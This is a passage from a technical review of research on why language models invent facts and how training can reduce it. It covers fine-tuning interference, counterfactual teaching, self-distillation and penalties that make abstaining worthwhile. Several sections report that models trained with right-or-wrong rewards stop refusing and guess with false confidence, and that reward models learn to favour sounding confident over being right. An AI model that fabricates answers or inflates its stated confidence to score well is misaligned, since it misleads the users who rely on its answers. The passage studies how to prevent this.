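In every case the model learned all the new facts. When the facts were about a million places with name-like names, its accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, it fell by about 4. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels made almost no difference, so the drop in accuracy depended on the name in the question and not on the answer.

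The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the original model's internal representations of each group were to those of real cities, with 1 meaning identical in direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 places from each group.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts |
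|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The internal representations of the held-out places also drifted, by about 11 percent during ordinary training on places with name-like labels, but by only about 5 percent when the labels were random identifiers or when training used self-distillation.

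### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an old model of memory, in which one set of weights stores many pairs of subjects and answers on top of one another. Each subject x has a key k_x, which is the network's internal representation of it. Each answer y has a direction u_y, and the model gives the answer whose score is highest. One training step on a new subject j with the answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

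change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how similar the network's representations of Bergadena and Milan are. Milan is forgotten once "Greece" overtakes "Italy".

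Suppose "Italy" leads "Greece" by 2 for Milan, and each new Greek place would add 0.1 if its overlap with Milan were complete. With an overlap of 0.5, it takes 40 such places to close the gap, and with an overlap of 0.05 it takes 400 (all these numbers are invented). In practice, the new places belong to many countries and their effects partly cancel. What remains is a random disturbance, and the chance of forgetting depends on

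m / (η √(S/d)), with S = M × the average squared overlap.

Here m is the old answer's lead, M is the number of new facts and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. The model is more likely to forget the old answer when this ratio is smaller. Facts it had learned less securely have a smaller lead, which fits the larger losses on maybe-known facts.

The theory also suggests why self-distillation works better than restricting the weights. The KL term directly penalizes changes in the old answers, while a limit on how far the weights may move applies regardless of which answers the movement disturbs. Applying the KL term to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough to protect the old answers, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

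The measurements fit the formula less well than the ordering in the table suggests. Random identifiers have a similarity of 0.45, so a million of them give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give an S of at most 10,000, even with complete overlap. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, while the ten thousand name-like places caused a loss of 10.3 points.

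The theory could still be correct if the overlap that matters is much smaller for random identifiers than the measured similarity. This could happen, for example, if all of the model's representations share a component that inflates every comparison. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts orderings, and they acknowledge that its derivation assumes every new fact has a different answer, which was not true of the countries they used. The experiments with invented names are better evidence for interference than the formula is.

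### What the identifiers rule out

The results with identifiers are strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, at least for models and datasets of this size. A million facts about identifiers presumably take up about as much capacity as a million facts about places with realistic names, yet they displaced very little old knowledge.

They also show that training a model to answer unfamiliar questions does not by itself make it forget facts it knew, such as where Milan is. This weakens the conclusion that Gekhman and colleagues drew from the spread of harm to new kinds of question. The names in those questions resembled ordinary names, so the harm could have spread through interference.

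Habits may still contribute to forgetting. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city, so a habit learned on such codes might never transfer to Milan, while one learned on "Bergadena" might. Dang and colleagues also found that a few known examples late in training restored the recall of facts the examples didn't mention, which is hard to explain if overwriting is the only cause. Their runs were short, and probably ended before the model had learned most of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may reflect damaged recall rather than lost knowledge.

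These experiments do not test Schulman and Goldberg's proposal, because all the held-out facts used to compare the three explanations were highly known before training. A model could learn to invent a country for every village it has no information about and still place Milan in Italy, because the stored answer would remain the most probable one. The near-zero forgetting with random identifiers could therefore have occurred with no increase in fabrication or with a large one.

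A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on places with realistic names and another on random identifiers, then ask both about real villages that the original model did not know. The original model would need to abstain on some of these questions, or the test could not detect a rise in guessing. The closest existing evidence is the TriviaQA experiment by Kang and colleagues.

Protection against forgetting may not reduce fabrication. Self-distillation keeps a model's predictions close to its earlier ones, so if the earlier model fabricated answers when it lacked the facts, the new one presumably will too. If a developer used self-distillation to teach a model about a thousand local composers, the model might still give Salzburg as Mozart's birthplace but invent a birthplace for any local composer missing from the list.

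## Training with expert corrections and on the model's own attempts

A language model learns to treat earlier words as evidence because a single author who knew the facts wrote each training text. To learn to discount its own words, it needs examples in which it wrote the earlier words and what follows depends on the truth. An expert who knows the hidden information can supply these examples by responding to what the model has done. The model can also get them without an expert, by acting and observing the result.

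### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues call the method with an expert counterfactual teaching. The expert knows θ and the model does not. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to every action the expert might take next.
2. The model draws an action of its own from these probabilities.
3. The expert states what she would have done. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her answer.
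4. The training program discards her answer and adds the model's own action to the history. The environment reacts to that action, and the model also trains on predicting the reaction.

Training never penalizes the model for what it did, only for giving too little probability to what the expert would have done.

Suppose the player in the prize-or-frog problem has to name a box twice before opening it. In recordings of an informed expert, the expert always names the same box both times, and that box always holds the prize. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict both with certainty.

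Under counterfactual teaching, the model names a box at random, say box 1. The expert then says what she would name next. Her answer is box 1 in half of these games and box 2 in the other half, because the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize was. If the model gives box 1 a probability of p, its average loss is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is ½. When the model opens box 1, it finds the prize half the time, so it learns to give the prize a probability of ½ too. But if it finds a frog, the expert's next answer is always box 2. The model therefore learns to infer where the prize is from what it finds in the box, not from which box it chose.

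The argument extends to longer tasks. Among all training games with the same visible history, the share with a particular θ is proportional to

P(θ) × (probability of the model's actions) × (probability of the observations given θ).

The model has no access to θ, so the middle factor is the same for every θ and cancels. This leaves the formula for intervening, and the model learns to predict the expert's answers averaged over the probabilities that formula gives. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best predictions and that training finds them.

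In a conversation, the same word can come from the user or the model, but it counts as evidence only when it comes from the user. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the two cases as different symbols. A history of three yes-or-no symbols then has 64 possible forms instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each.

Like intervening, counterfactual teaching would not make a model hedge, because a biographer with the register entry in front of her would still answer "Graz" rather than "probably Graz".

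### The same procedure in robotics

Robotics researchers already had a very similar procedure called DAgger. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the learner first trains on recorded demonstrations. It then acts on its own while an expert says what she would do in each situation it reaches. The trainers add her answers to the data, retrain the learner, and repeat. For safety, the expert makes some of the decisions in early rounds.

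DAgger serves a different purpose, to stop small errors from accumulating. A driving model trained on recordings of good drivers may drift toward the edge of the road, into situations the recordings don't cover, and handle them badly. A learner that predicted the expert exactly would not drift, so DAgger would add little. But when the expert has information the learner lacks, even an ideal learner needs the expert's answers, because a model trained only on recordings will treat its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew, however large the model is.

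Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, note that counterfactual teaching with the usual logarithmic loss is equivalent to FORWARD, an algorithm that two of DAgger's inventors published in 2010. They also tested when plain cloning fails, using a five-armed bandit with a noisy signal after each pull indicating whether the arm was the right one. Cloning worked for some combinations of expert error and signal noise and failed for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, the learner kept pulling the first arm it had tried and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 rounds. Learners trained on their own actions matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information.

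An example shows why the boundary is sharp. Suppose the expert chooses the right arm 80 percent of the time and each wrong arm 5 percent of the time. A cloned learner that has settled on a wrong arm treats each pull of it as evidence, by a factor of 16, that the arm is right. If the signal is wrong 2 percent of the time, each pull and its signal together lower the odds of the wrong arm against the right one by about 62 percent (geometric average), and the learner leaves the wrong arm. If the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time, they multiply those odds by about 2.8, and the learner keeps pulling the wrong arm. A less reliable expert is safer to clone because the learner treats each choice as weaker evidence.

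Experts are expensive, and they find it awkward to label actions they aren't taking. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people who label driving actions without controlling the car tend to give worse labels, because the car does not seem to respond to them. To label text for a language model, someone who knew the hidden facts would have to say, throughout a text she didn't write, how she would have continued it.

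### Why more recordings do not help

Developers have far more recorded text than access to experts, but a recording cannot show how the expert would respond to the model's own choices. Suppose a recording shows an expert opening box 2 and finding a prize, but the model chooses box 1 while training on it. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1 or where the expert would have looked next. The trainers could switch to a recording that begins with the expert opening box 1, but the prize may have been in a different place in that recording.

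The problem remains even when the data cover every situation. If experts open the right box 95 percent of the time, every combination of box and contents eventually appears, but 95 percent of the recordings that begin with box 1 will show a prize there. A million more recordings would only measure that 95 percent more precisely, while the correct figure for a box the model picked at random is 50 percent.

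Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem and conclude that it requires assumptions about what the hidden information might be. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), for example, assumes that the hidden variable stays the same throughout each recording. That is reasonable for a composer's birthplace, but the thousands of facts behind an ordinary web page are much harder to list.

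### A padlock with five unknown switches

A model doesn't need an expert to correct it if it can see the real results of its actions. Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this with a padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, and those for the other five varied. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so they needed at most 15 moves. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned from records of their moves. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had no way to know the other five.

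In these records, the lock always opened once the expert had flipped the last switches. The model therefore learned to predict that the lock would open after its own moves too, although those moves were guesses. Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, marked each game as a success or a failure, and trained it further on those games. They also trained a third model from scratch on random moves.

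| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random moves | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of whether the lock has opened and the true chance. The starting value of 1.3863 is ln 4, the value for a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. Training the model on its own games removed most of this false certainty.

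Its skill hardly changed. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches at most once tries at most six of their 32 possible settings, and so opens the lock at most 19 percent of the time. To do better, the player would have to flip switches back and try again, which the experts never had to do. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 10,240 games, and in a test of that size a gain of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

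This works because the model acts without seeing the code, so the results of its moves follow the probabilities for an intervention. Retraining teaches the model these probabilities instead of the experts'. The trainers don't need to know the hidden state, but the hidden state must be independent of the model's action, and the results must be real. For example, training a model on its own unchecked biographies would not teach it where composers were born.

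The evidence comes from a very small model, and the formal treatment covers hidden information at only a single step. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may reduce self-delusion in language models, but they did not test this. Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover well from their own errors is consistent with the suggestion, since developers usually train such models on the models' own attempts. The recovery could also have other causes, such as the models' tendency to work out an answer again.

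Douglas and colleagues also studied predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its present move as if a weaker player would make its later ones. This is why their card-playing model opened with a heart two times out of three, although three diamonds always win. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. Once it always follows a diamond with two more, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the probability of doing so rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a draw counted as half a win. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees that only in the limit.

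### A teacher that has seen the answer

Many mathematics datasets include a worked solution to each problem. These datasets record the hidden information, so a model that reads it can take the expert's place. On-policy self-distillation, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced for reasoning, uses this idea. The student writes an attempt from the problem alone. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that has also seen the solution. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them.

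This is in effect counterfactual teaching with a model as the expert, since the student's own words stay in the history and the loss depends on how an informed teacher would continue them. One would therefore expect the student to stop treating its earlier steps as the work of someone who had the solution, but also to copy the teacher's confident manner. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work attributing the method's failures in mathematics to the averaging over informed teachers that Hossain and colleagues analyzed.

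According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the founding experiments raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 36.7 to 43.9 at its best checkpoint and 41.1 at the end of training. But the AIME has only thirty questions, and scores can differ by up to fifteen points between random seeds.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones that are all the same. The student writes each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and would write that digit at every position. But at every step, given the digits the student has written so far, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student's best prediction of the teacher therefore remains 50-50, and training changes nothing.

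Ordinary cloning would solve this task. A student trained on strings the teacher wrote would pick its first digit at random, treat it as evidence of what the teacher saw, and repeat it to the end. The same inference can produce an invented Viennese childhood, but it is useful here because the task rewards consistency and no digit is true or false. Training that removes self-delusion can also remove this useful way of sticking to a choice, as happened with the composer whose birthplace changed between paragraphs.

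### Whether the student loses its doubts

Kim and colleagues tested whether student models stop expressing uncertainty when trained on their own text. They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from whether each final answer was right. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME from 54.7 to 56.0 and slightly increased its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe". Self-distillation from a teacher that saw the full solution sharply reduced the use of those words and lowered the score by about 40 percent. The damage was smaller when the teacher saw only the short final write-up, without the working.

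Letting the student write the text therefore doesn't protect its expressions of doubt. The effect seems to depend on whether the training signal comes from a teacher that already has the answer. GRPO's signal depends only on how the model's own attempts turned out. GRPO doesn't always increase expressions of doubt. It reduced them in Qwen3-8B, which used even more of them at the start, but distillation reduced them further.

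The lower scores could still have come from shorter answers or some other side effect, so Kim and colleagues ran GRPO again with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words they had counted. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing the words does harm, but because the penalty also shortened the answers, it doesn't show whether the harm came from expressing less doubt or from thinking for less time. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that fine-tuning on correct answers without expressed uncertainty lowered one model's AIME score from 13.3 to 6.7 percent and another's from 16.7 to 3.3 percent, which are drops of two and four questions on a thirty-question test.

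Losing these words does little harm when new problems resemble the old ones. On a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, distillation shortened the answers and quickly improved the scores. With up to 128 mathematics problems to train on, it reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and students trained on the fewest problems did worst on unfamiliar tests. Updating the teacher along with the student made the results worse, probably because each more confident student became the next teacher.

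It is less clear that the solution itself causes these changes. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found no consistent benefit from showing the teacher the correct solution. The students' predictions moved more toward the original model's reasoning in thinking mode than toward what the solution added. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a teacher shown the solution to an unrelated problem produced better students, on average, than one shown only the right answer. A student may therefore learn largely from how a teacher behaves with any worked example in its prompt. If so, some of the lost doubt could come from copying the teacher's style and have little to do with what the teacher knew.

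### Confidence in the student's own work

Stated confidence is a more direct test because we can compare it with how often the student is right. The model averaged 30 percent correct alone and 98 percent with the full solution on the problems Kim and colleagues used to study the teacher's style. A teacher with the solution could accurately state 98 percent confidence, but a student that copied the claim would be far too confident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the teacher's success rate is too high a target for the student's confidence whenever the extra information helps on average.

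They propose keeping the teacher's reasoning and replacing only its confidence. During training, the student attempts each problem several times (eight is enough) and learns to state the share of correct attempts as its confidence. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Training | Science: correct | Science: stated confidence | Tool use: correct | Tool use: stated confidence |
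|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 90 | 65 | 97 |
| Teacher shown a demonstration | 49 | 97 | 68 | 100 |
| The same, with confidence replaced | 50 | 38 | 71 | 70 |
| Teacher shown feedback | 81 | 94 | 66 | 97 |
| The same, with confidence replaced | 80 | 77 | 71 | 65 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary distillation raised stated confidence in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two kinds of task and two kinds of teacher. Accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed every time, although Zhang and colleagues write that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Confidence could still become less informative. On tool use, the chance that a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40 to 8.5 percent after training with demonstrations, largely because almost all its answers had near-certain stated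 confidence.

Replacing the confidence raised that chance to 55.5 percent without reducing accuracy, though it left the model 12 points underconfident on science. The method works because the new target depends on what the student can do without the solution, but it requires a way to check the student's attempts. Without one, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate from agreement among the answers, using the teacher's answer as an anchor.

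## Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Schulman and Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to succeed where supervised fine-tuning fails, because the grader scores an answer the model wrote itself. A model that has stored the composer's birthplace will nearly always score well by naming it, and a model that has to guess will usually score badly. The score therefore depends on what the model has stored, although the grader needs only the right answer.

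Goldberg concedes that a few lucky guesses may at first teach a model to make things up. But most invented answers are wrong, so he expects longer training to push the model toward relying on what it knows or abstaining. He also gives a more general argument from learning theory. Demonstrations are all positive examples, so a careless teacher can leave a learner with the wrong rule by omitting the cases that would refute it. For example, a teacher who only demonstrates questions about famous composers never shows the learner a case where it should not name a town. A learner that tries its own answers and gets negative feedback depends much less on the teacher's choice of examples.

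He foresees some practical problems. If a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward, so he suggests first teaching it the phrase with some supervised training, as Kang and colleagues later did. Human grading is slow and expensive, so he proposes that a second language model compare each answer with a reference answer written by a person. He also warns that the scores are hard to get right, and suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

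### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero when p > c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the trainers set c/(1 + c) = t and solve for c:

c = t/(1 − t).

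A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent requires 3, and 90 percent requires 9. Kalai and colleagues, who recommend this rule, list a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but by their formula 2 points corresponds to 67 percent. Kang and colleagues' scores of +2 and −3 follow the same rule with a threshold of 60 percent.

In the three-town example, the model's best guess is Vienna, which is right half the time. With a threshold of 75 percent, naming Vienna earns 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 point on average, so the model does better by abstaining. If the prompt contains the register entry, naming the town earns the full point. The trainers use the same rule in both cases and don't have to find out what the model has stored. But the model needs some internal sign that it is guessing, and pretraining seems to provide one for unfamiliar names.

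Under plain right-or-wrong grading, the penalty c for a wrong answer is zero, and so is the confidence threshold for answering. A guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is. This means that replacing imitation with reinforcement learning is not enough to stop a model from inventing answers. Goldberg's prediction that invented answers will disappear depends on a wrong answer scoring worse than an abstention.

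### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare language models preserve this incentive. They compare a model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. As an invented example, suppose two models can answer the same 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers earn nothing, the abstaining model scores 60 and the guessing model scores 64. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the abstaining model still scores 60, but the guessing model scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

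"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and general instructions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and the scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance could rank below a fair answer containing invented details. Several benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right.

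"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a separate test for hallucination would not change much, because a model that abstains more would score better on that test but worse on all the others. Web search would not remove the incentive to guess either, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. The paper proposes changing the main benchmarks instead, by stating a confidence threshold and the matching penalty in each question. A single model can then do best at every threshold, whereas with a hidden penalty it can't adjust its caution to match, and the ranking depends on a number the testers picked. Several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions.

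The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of present-day hallucination comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues support that part of the argument with a survey of grading rules, not an experiment. Developers may have other reasons to favor confident models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference, and a language model trained against that reward model can score higher by sounding confident than by being right. Changing the benchmark rules would not remove that incentive.

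### What the InstructGPT paper measured

In the InstructGPT results, supervised models reportedly hallucinated less than those trained with reinforcement learning, which looked like a counterexample to Schulman's proposal. Whether it is one depends largely on what OpenAI counted as hallucination. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) uses the term for making up information on closed-domain tasks such as summarization, and labelers marked each answer yes or no. These are what Goldberg calls text-grounded queries, and he expected supervised training to work well for them. The rates usually quoted from the paper, 21 percent for InstructGPT and 41 percent for GPT-3, are for the same tasks and don't include the supervised model.

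The reward was also quite different from the rule above. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The experiment therefore tested reinforcement learning on human preferences, without a fixed penalty for false claims.

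The paper pooled the model sizes in its main chart because it had limited data. A comparison at a single size uses even fewer answers, so neither side should rely heavily on the claim that the supervised model did better only at the largest size.

The paper's closest test of knowledge-seeking questions is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter models in percent. Other models, trained for the purpose, judged the answers. Answers that decline to comment count as "true" but not as "informative".

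| | GPT-3 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Plain questions: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Told to abstain unless certain: true | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| Told to abstain unless certain: true and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

Contrary to the objection, both models trained with reinforcement learning gave many more true answers to plain questions than the supervised model did. But when the prompt included sample questions and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT gave false answers 39 percent of the time and the supervised model only 15 percent. The supervised model achieved this mostly by saying little, since only a fifth of its answers were both true and informative. With the same instruction but no sample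 questions, InstructGPT again did better, giving true answers 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the supervised model.

For InstructGPT, unlike the model in the column to its left, OpenAI mixed ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tests. This extra imitation may have brought back some guessing, but it made little difference on plain questions.

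TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of the imitation argument. Its questions cover things many people get wrong, so a model that repeats a myth is copying misinformed authors rather than authors who knew more than it does. The InstructGPT results are therefore weak evidence either way about invented birthplaces.

### Refusals after right-or-wrong training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested right-or-wrong rewards more directly. They started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had a language model, o3-mini, make some unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one altered problem, someone writes a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest, but the altered version leaves out where the run began. A model trained with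 ordinary rewards assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The researchers trained four models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable, and rewarded only refusals on those problems. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable problems each model refused after training.

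| Model | Mathematics: ordinary training | Mathematics: with unanswerable problems | Factual: ordinary training | Factual: with unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 73 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 75 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

According to Shi and colleagues, ordinary training could lower refusal rates by more than 80 percent. This is expected from the scoring rule, because refusals never earned a reward in ordinary training. The models stopped refusing even though the prompt still included an instruction to do so. Adding unanswerable problems restored refusals in the three larger models, but in the smallest it hardly restored them on mathematics. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on four tests of answerable problems and by up to 10 points on a fifth, which has only 40 questions.

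Shi and colleagues conclude that the mixed training teaches models to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward supports a narrower conclusion. A refusal earns a point only if the problem is unanswerable, so a model should refuse when it estimates that the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than its own answer is to be right. If it has a 5 percent chance of solving a hard problem, and the chance that the problem is unanswerable is 2 percent, it should still guess. The training therefore rewards a model for noticing that a question is defective, but penalizes it for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a sound one. The factual test can't distinguish these behaviors, because it consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. If asked where an obscure composer was born, a model trained this way would still do best to guess a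 town, because the question has an answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the technology company ByteDance trained a model on the threshold rule itself. They used mathematics problems and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the matching penalty, and scored the answer accordingly.

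The training failed to make the model's refusals depend much on the threshold t in the prompt. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as t rose. The researchers think that changing the threshold from problem to problem made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn one consistent strategy.

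They then took the threshold out of the prompt. In the new version, the model states a confidence p along with its answer, and a program withholds the answer if p is below whatever threshold the user has set. The reward is the average score over all possible thresholds. To keep the average finite, they rescaled the scores to +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a withheld one, which leaves the break-even point at t. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average is

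2p − p² for a correct answer, and −p² for a wrong one.

If a model reports a probability p that its answer is right, and the true probability is q, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. When q is 30 percent, the model earns an average of 0.09 by reporting 30 percent and −0.27 by reporting 90 percent. An accurate report earns q² on average, so the model also earns more by being right more often.

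They also tried a method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Some forms of reinforcement learning train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will get. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that it is right, and one can use that estimate directly to decide whether to withhold the answer.

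The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. "Ranking" is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. "Gain" compares the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. It is a logarithm, and if the logarithm is natural, a gain of 0.7 means about twice as many right answers per wrong answer.

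| Model | Correct | Calibration error | Ranking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.63 | 72% | 0.08 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 36% | 0.56 | 79% | 0.10 |
| Rewards for honest confidence | 40% | 0.18 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Critic's prediction | 39% | 0.06 | 88% | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 71% | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 53% | 0.16 | 74% | 0.52 |

The new reward made the model's confidence far more informative without lowering its accuracy. Right-or-wrong rewards left the model badly overconfident, though slightly less than before. They therefore don't seem to damage stated confidence the way they damaged refusals.

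The comparison with GPT-5 makes the small model look better than it is. Wu and colleagues trained the small model on mathematics and on reporting confidence, but they only prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence as a number. The gain is also relative to each model's own starting performance. When answering everything, GPT-5 gave about two right answers for every wrong one, while the small model gave about two right answers for every three wrong ones.

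A long answer needs a confidence rating for each claim, but trainers usually know only whether the final result was right. Wu and colleagues had the model rate every step of a solution, combined the ratings into one number, and based the reward on that number. Multiplying the ratings worked well for whole answers but hid overconfidence in the steps, since ten steps rated 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent. Using the lowest rating instead pushes the model to give the weakest step the lowest confidence. A model trained this way rated a correct step above a wrong one 79 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent before training. A biography is harder because its claims don't lead to a final result that anyone can check.

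### From mathematics to facts

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about obscure facts, without further training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but worse than Grok 4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10, although they describe it as on par with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The small model answered just 6 percent of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies that its average stated confidence was still around 50 percent.

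One can restate these results as a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture by Kalai at MIT, reports that Anthropic used an evaluation of this kind in 2026. The table shows net scores per 100 questions calculated from Wu and colleagues' published figures, first with every question answered and then with every answer below 50 percent confidence withheld.

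| Model | Correct if it always answers | Net score, always answering | Net score, withholding below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | −12 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 9 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 31% | −38 | −3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% | −59 | −28 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6% | −88 | −80 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for honest confidence | 6% | −88 | −40 |

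A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which is better than four of the seven results in the last column. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to withhold. GPT-5 answered fewer correctly but scored much higher. Training the small model on mathematics with a reward for honest confidence halved its losses on factual questions, so some of the skill transfers. But the trained model still gave many wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50 percent. Wu and colleagues call calibration a skill independent of factual knowledge, which seems too strong for a model like this one. The critic's prediction transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.67.

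All of these models date from 2025, and their scores depend on the confidence they stated when asked. The scores don't measure how often the models would abstain in ordinary conversation.

### Announcing the penalty

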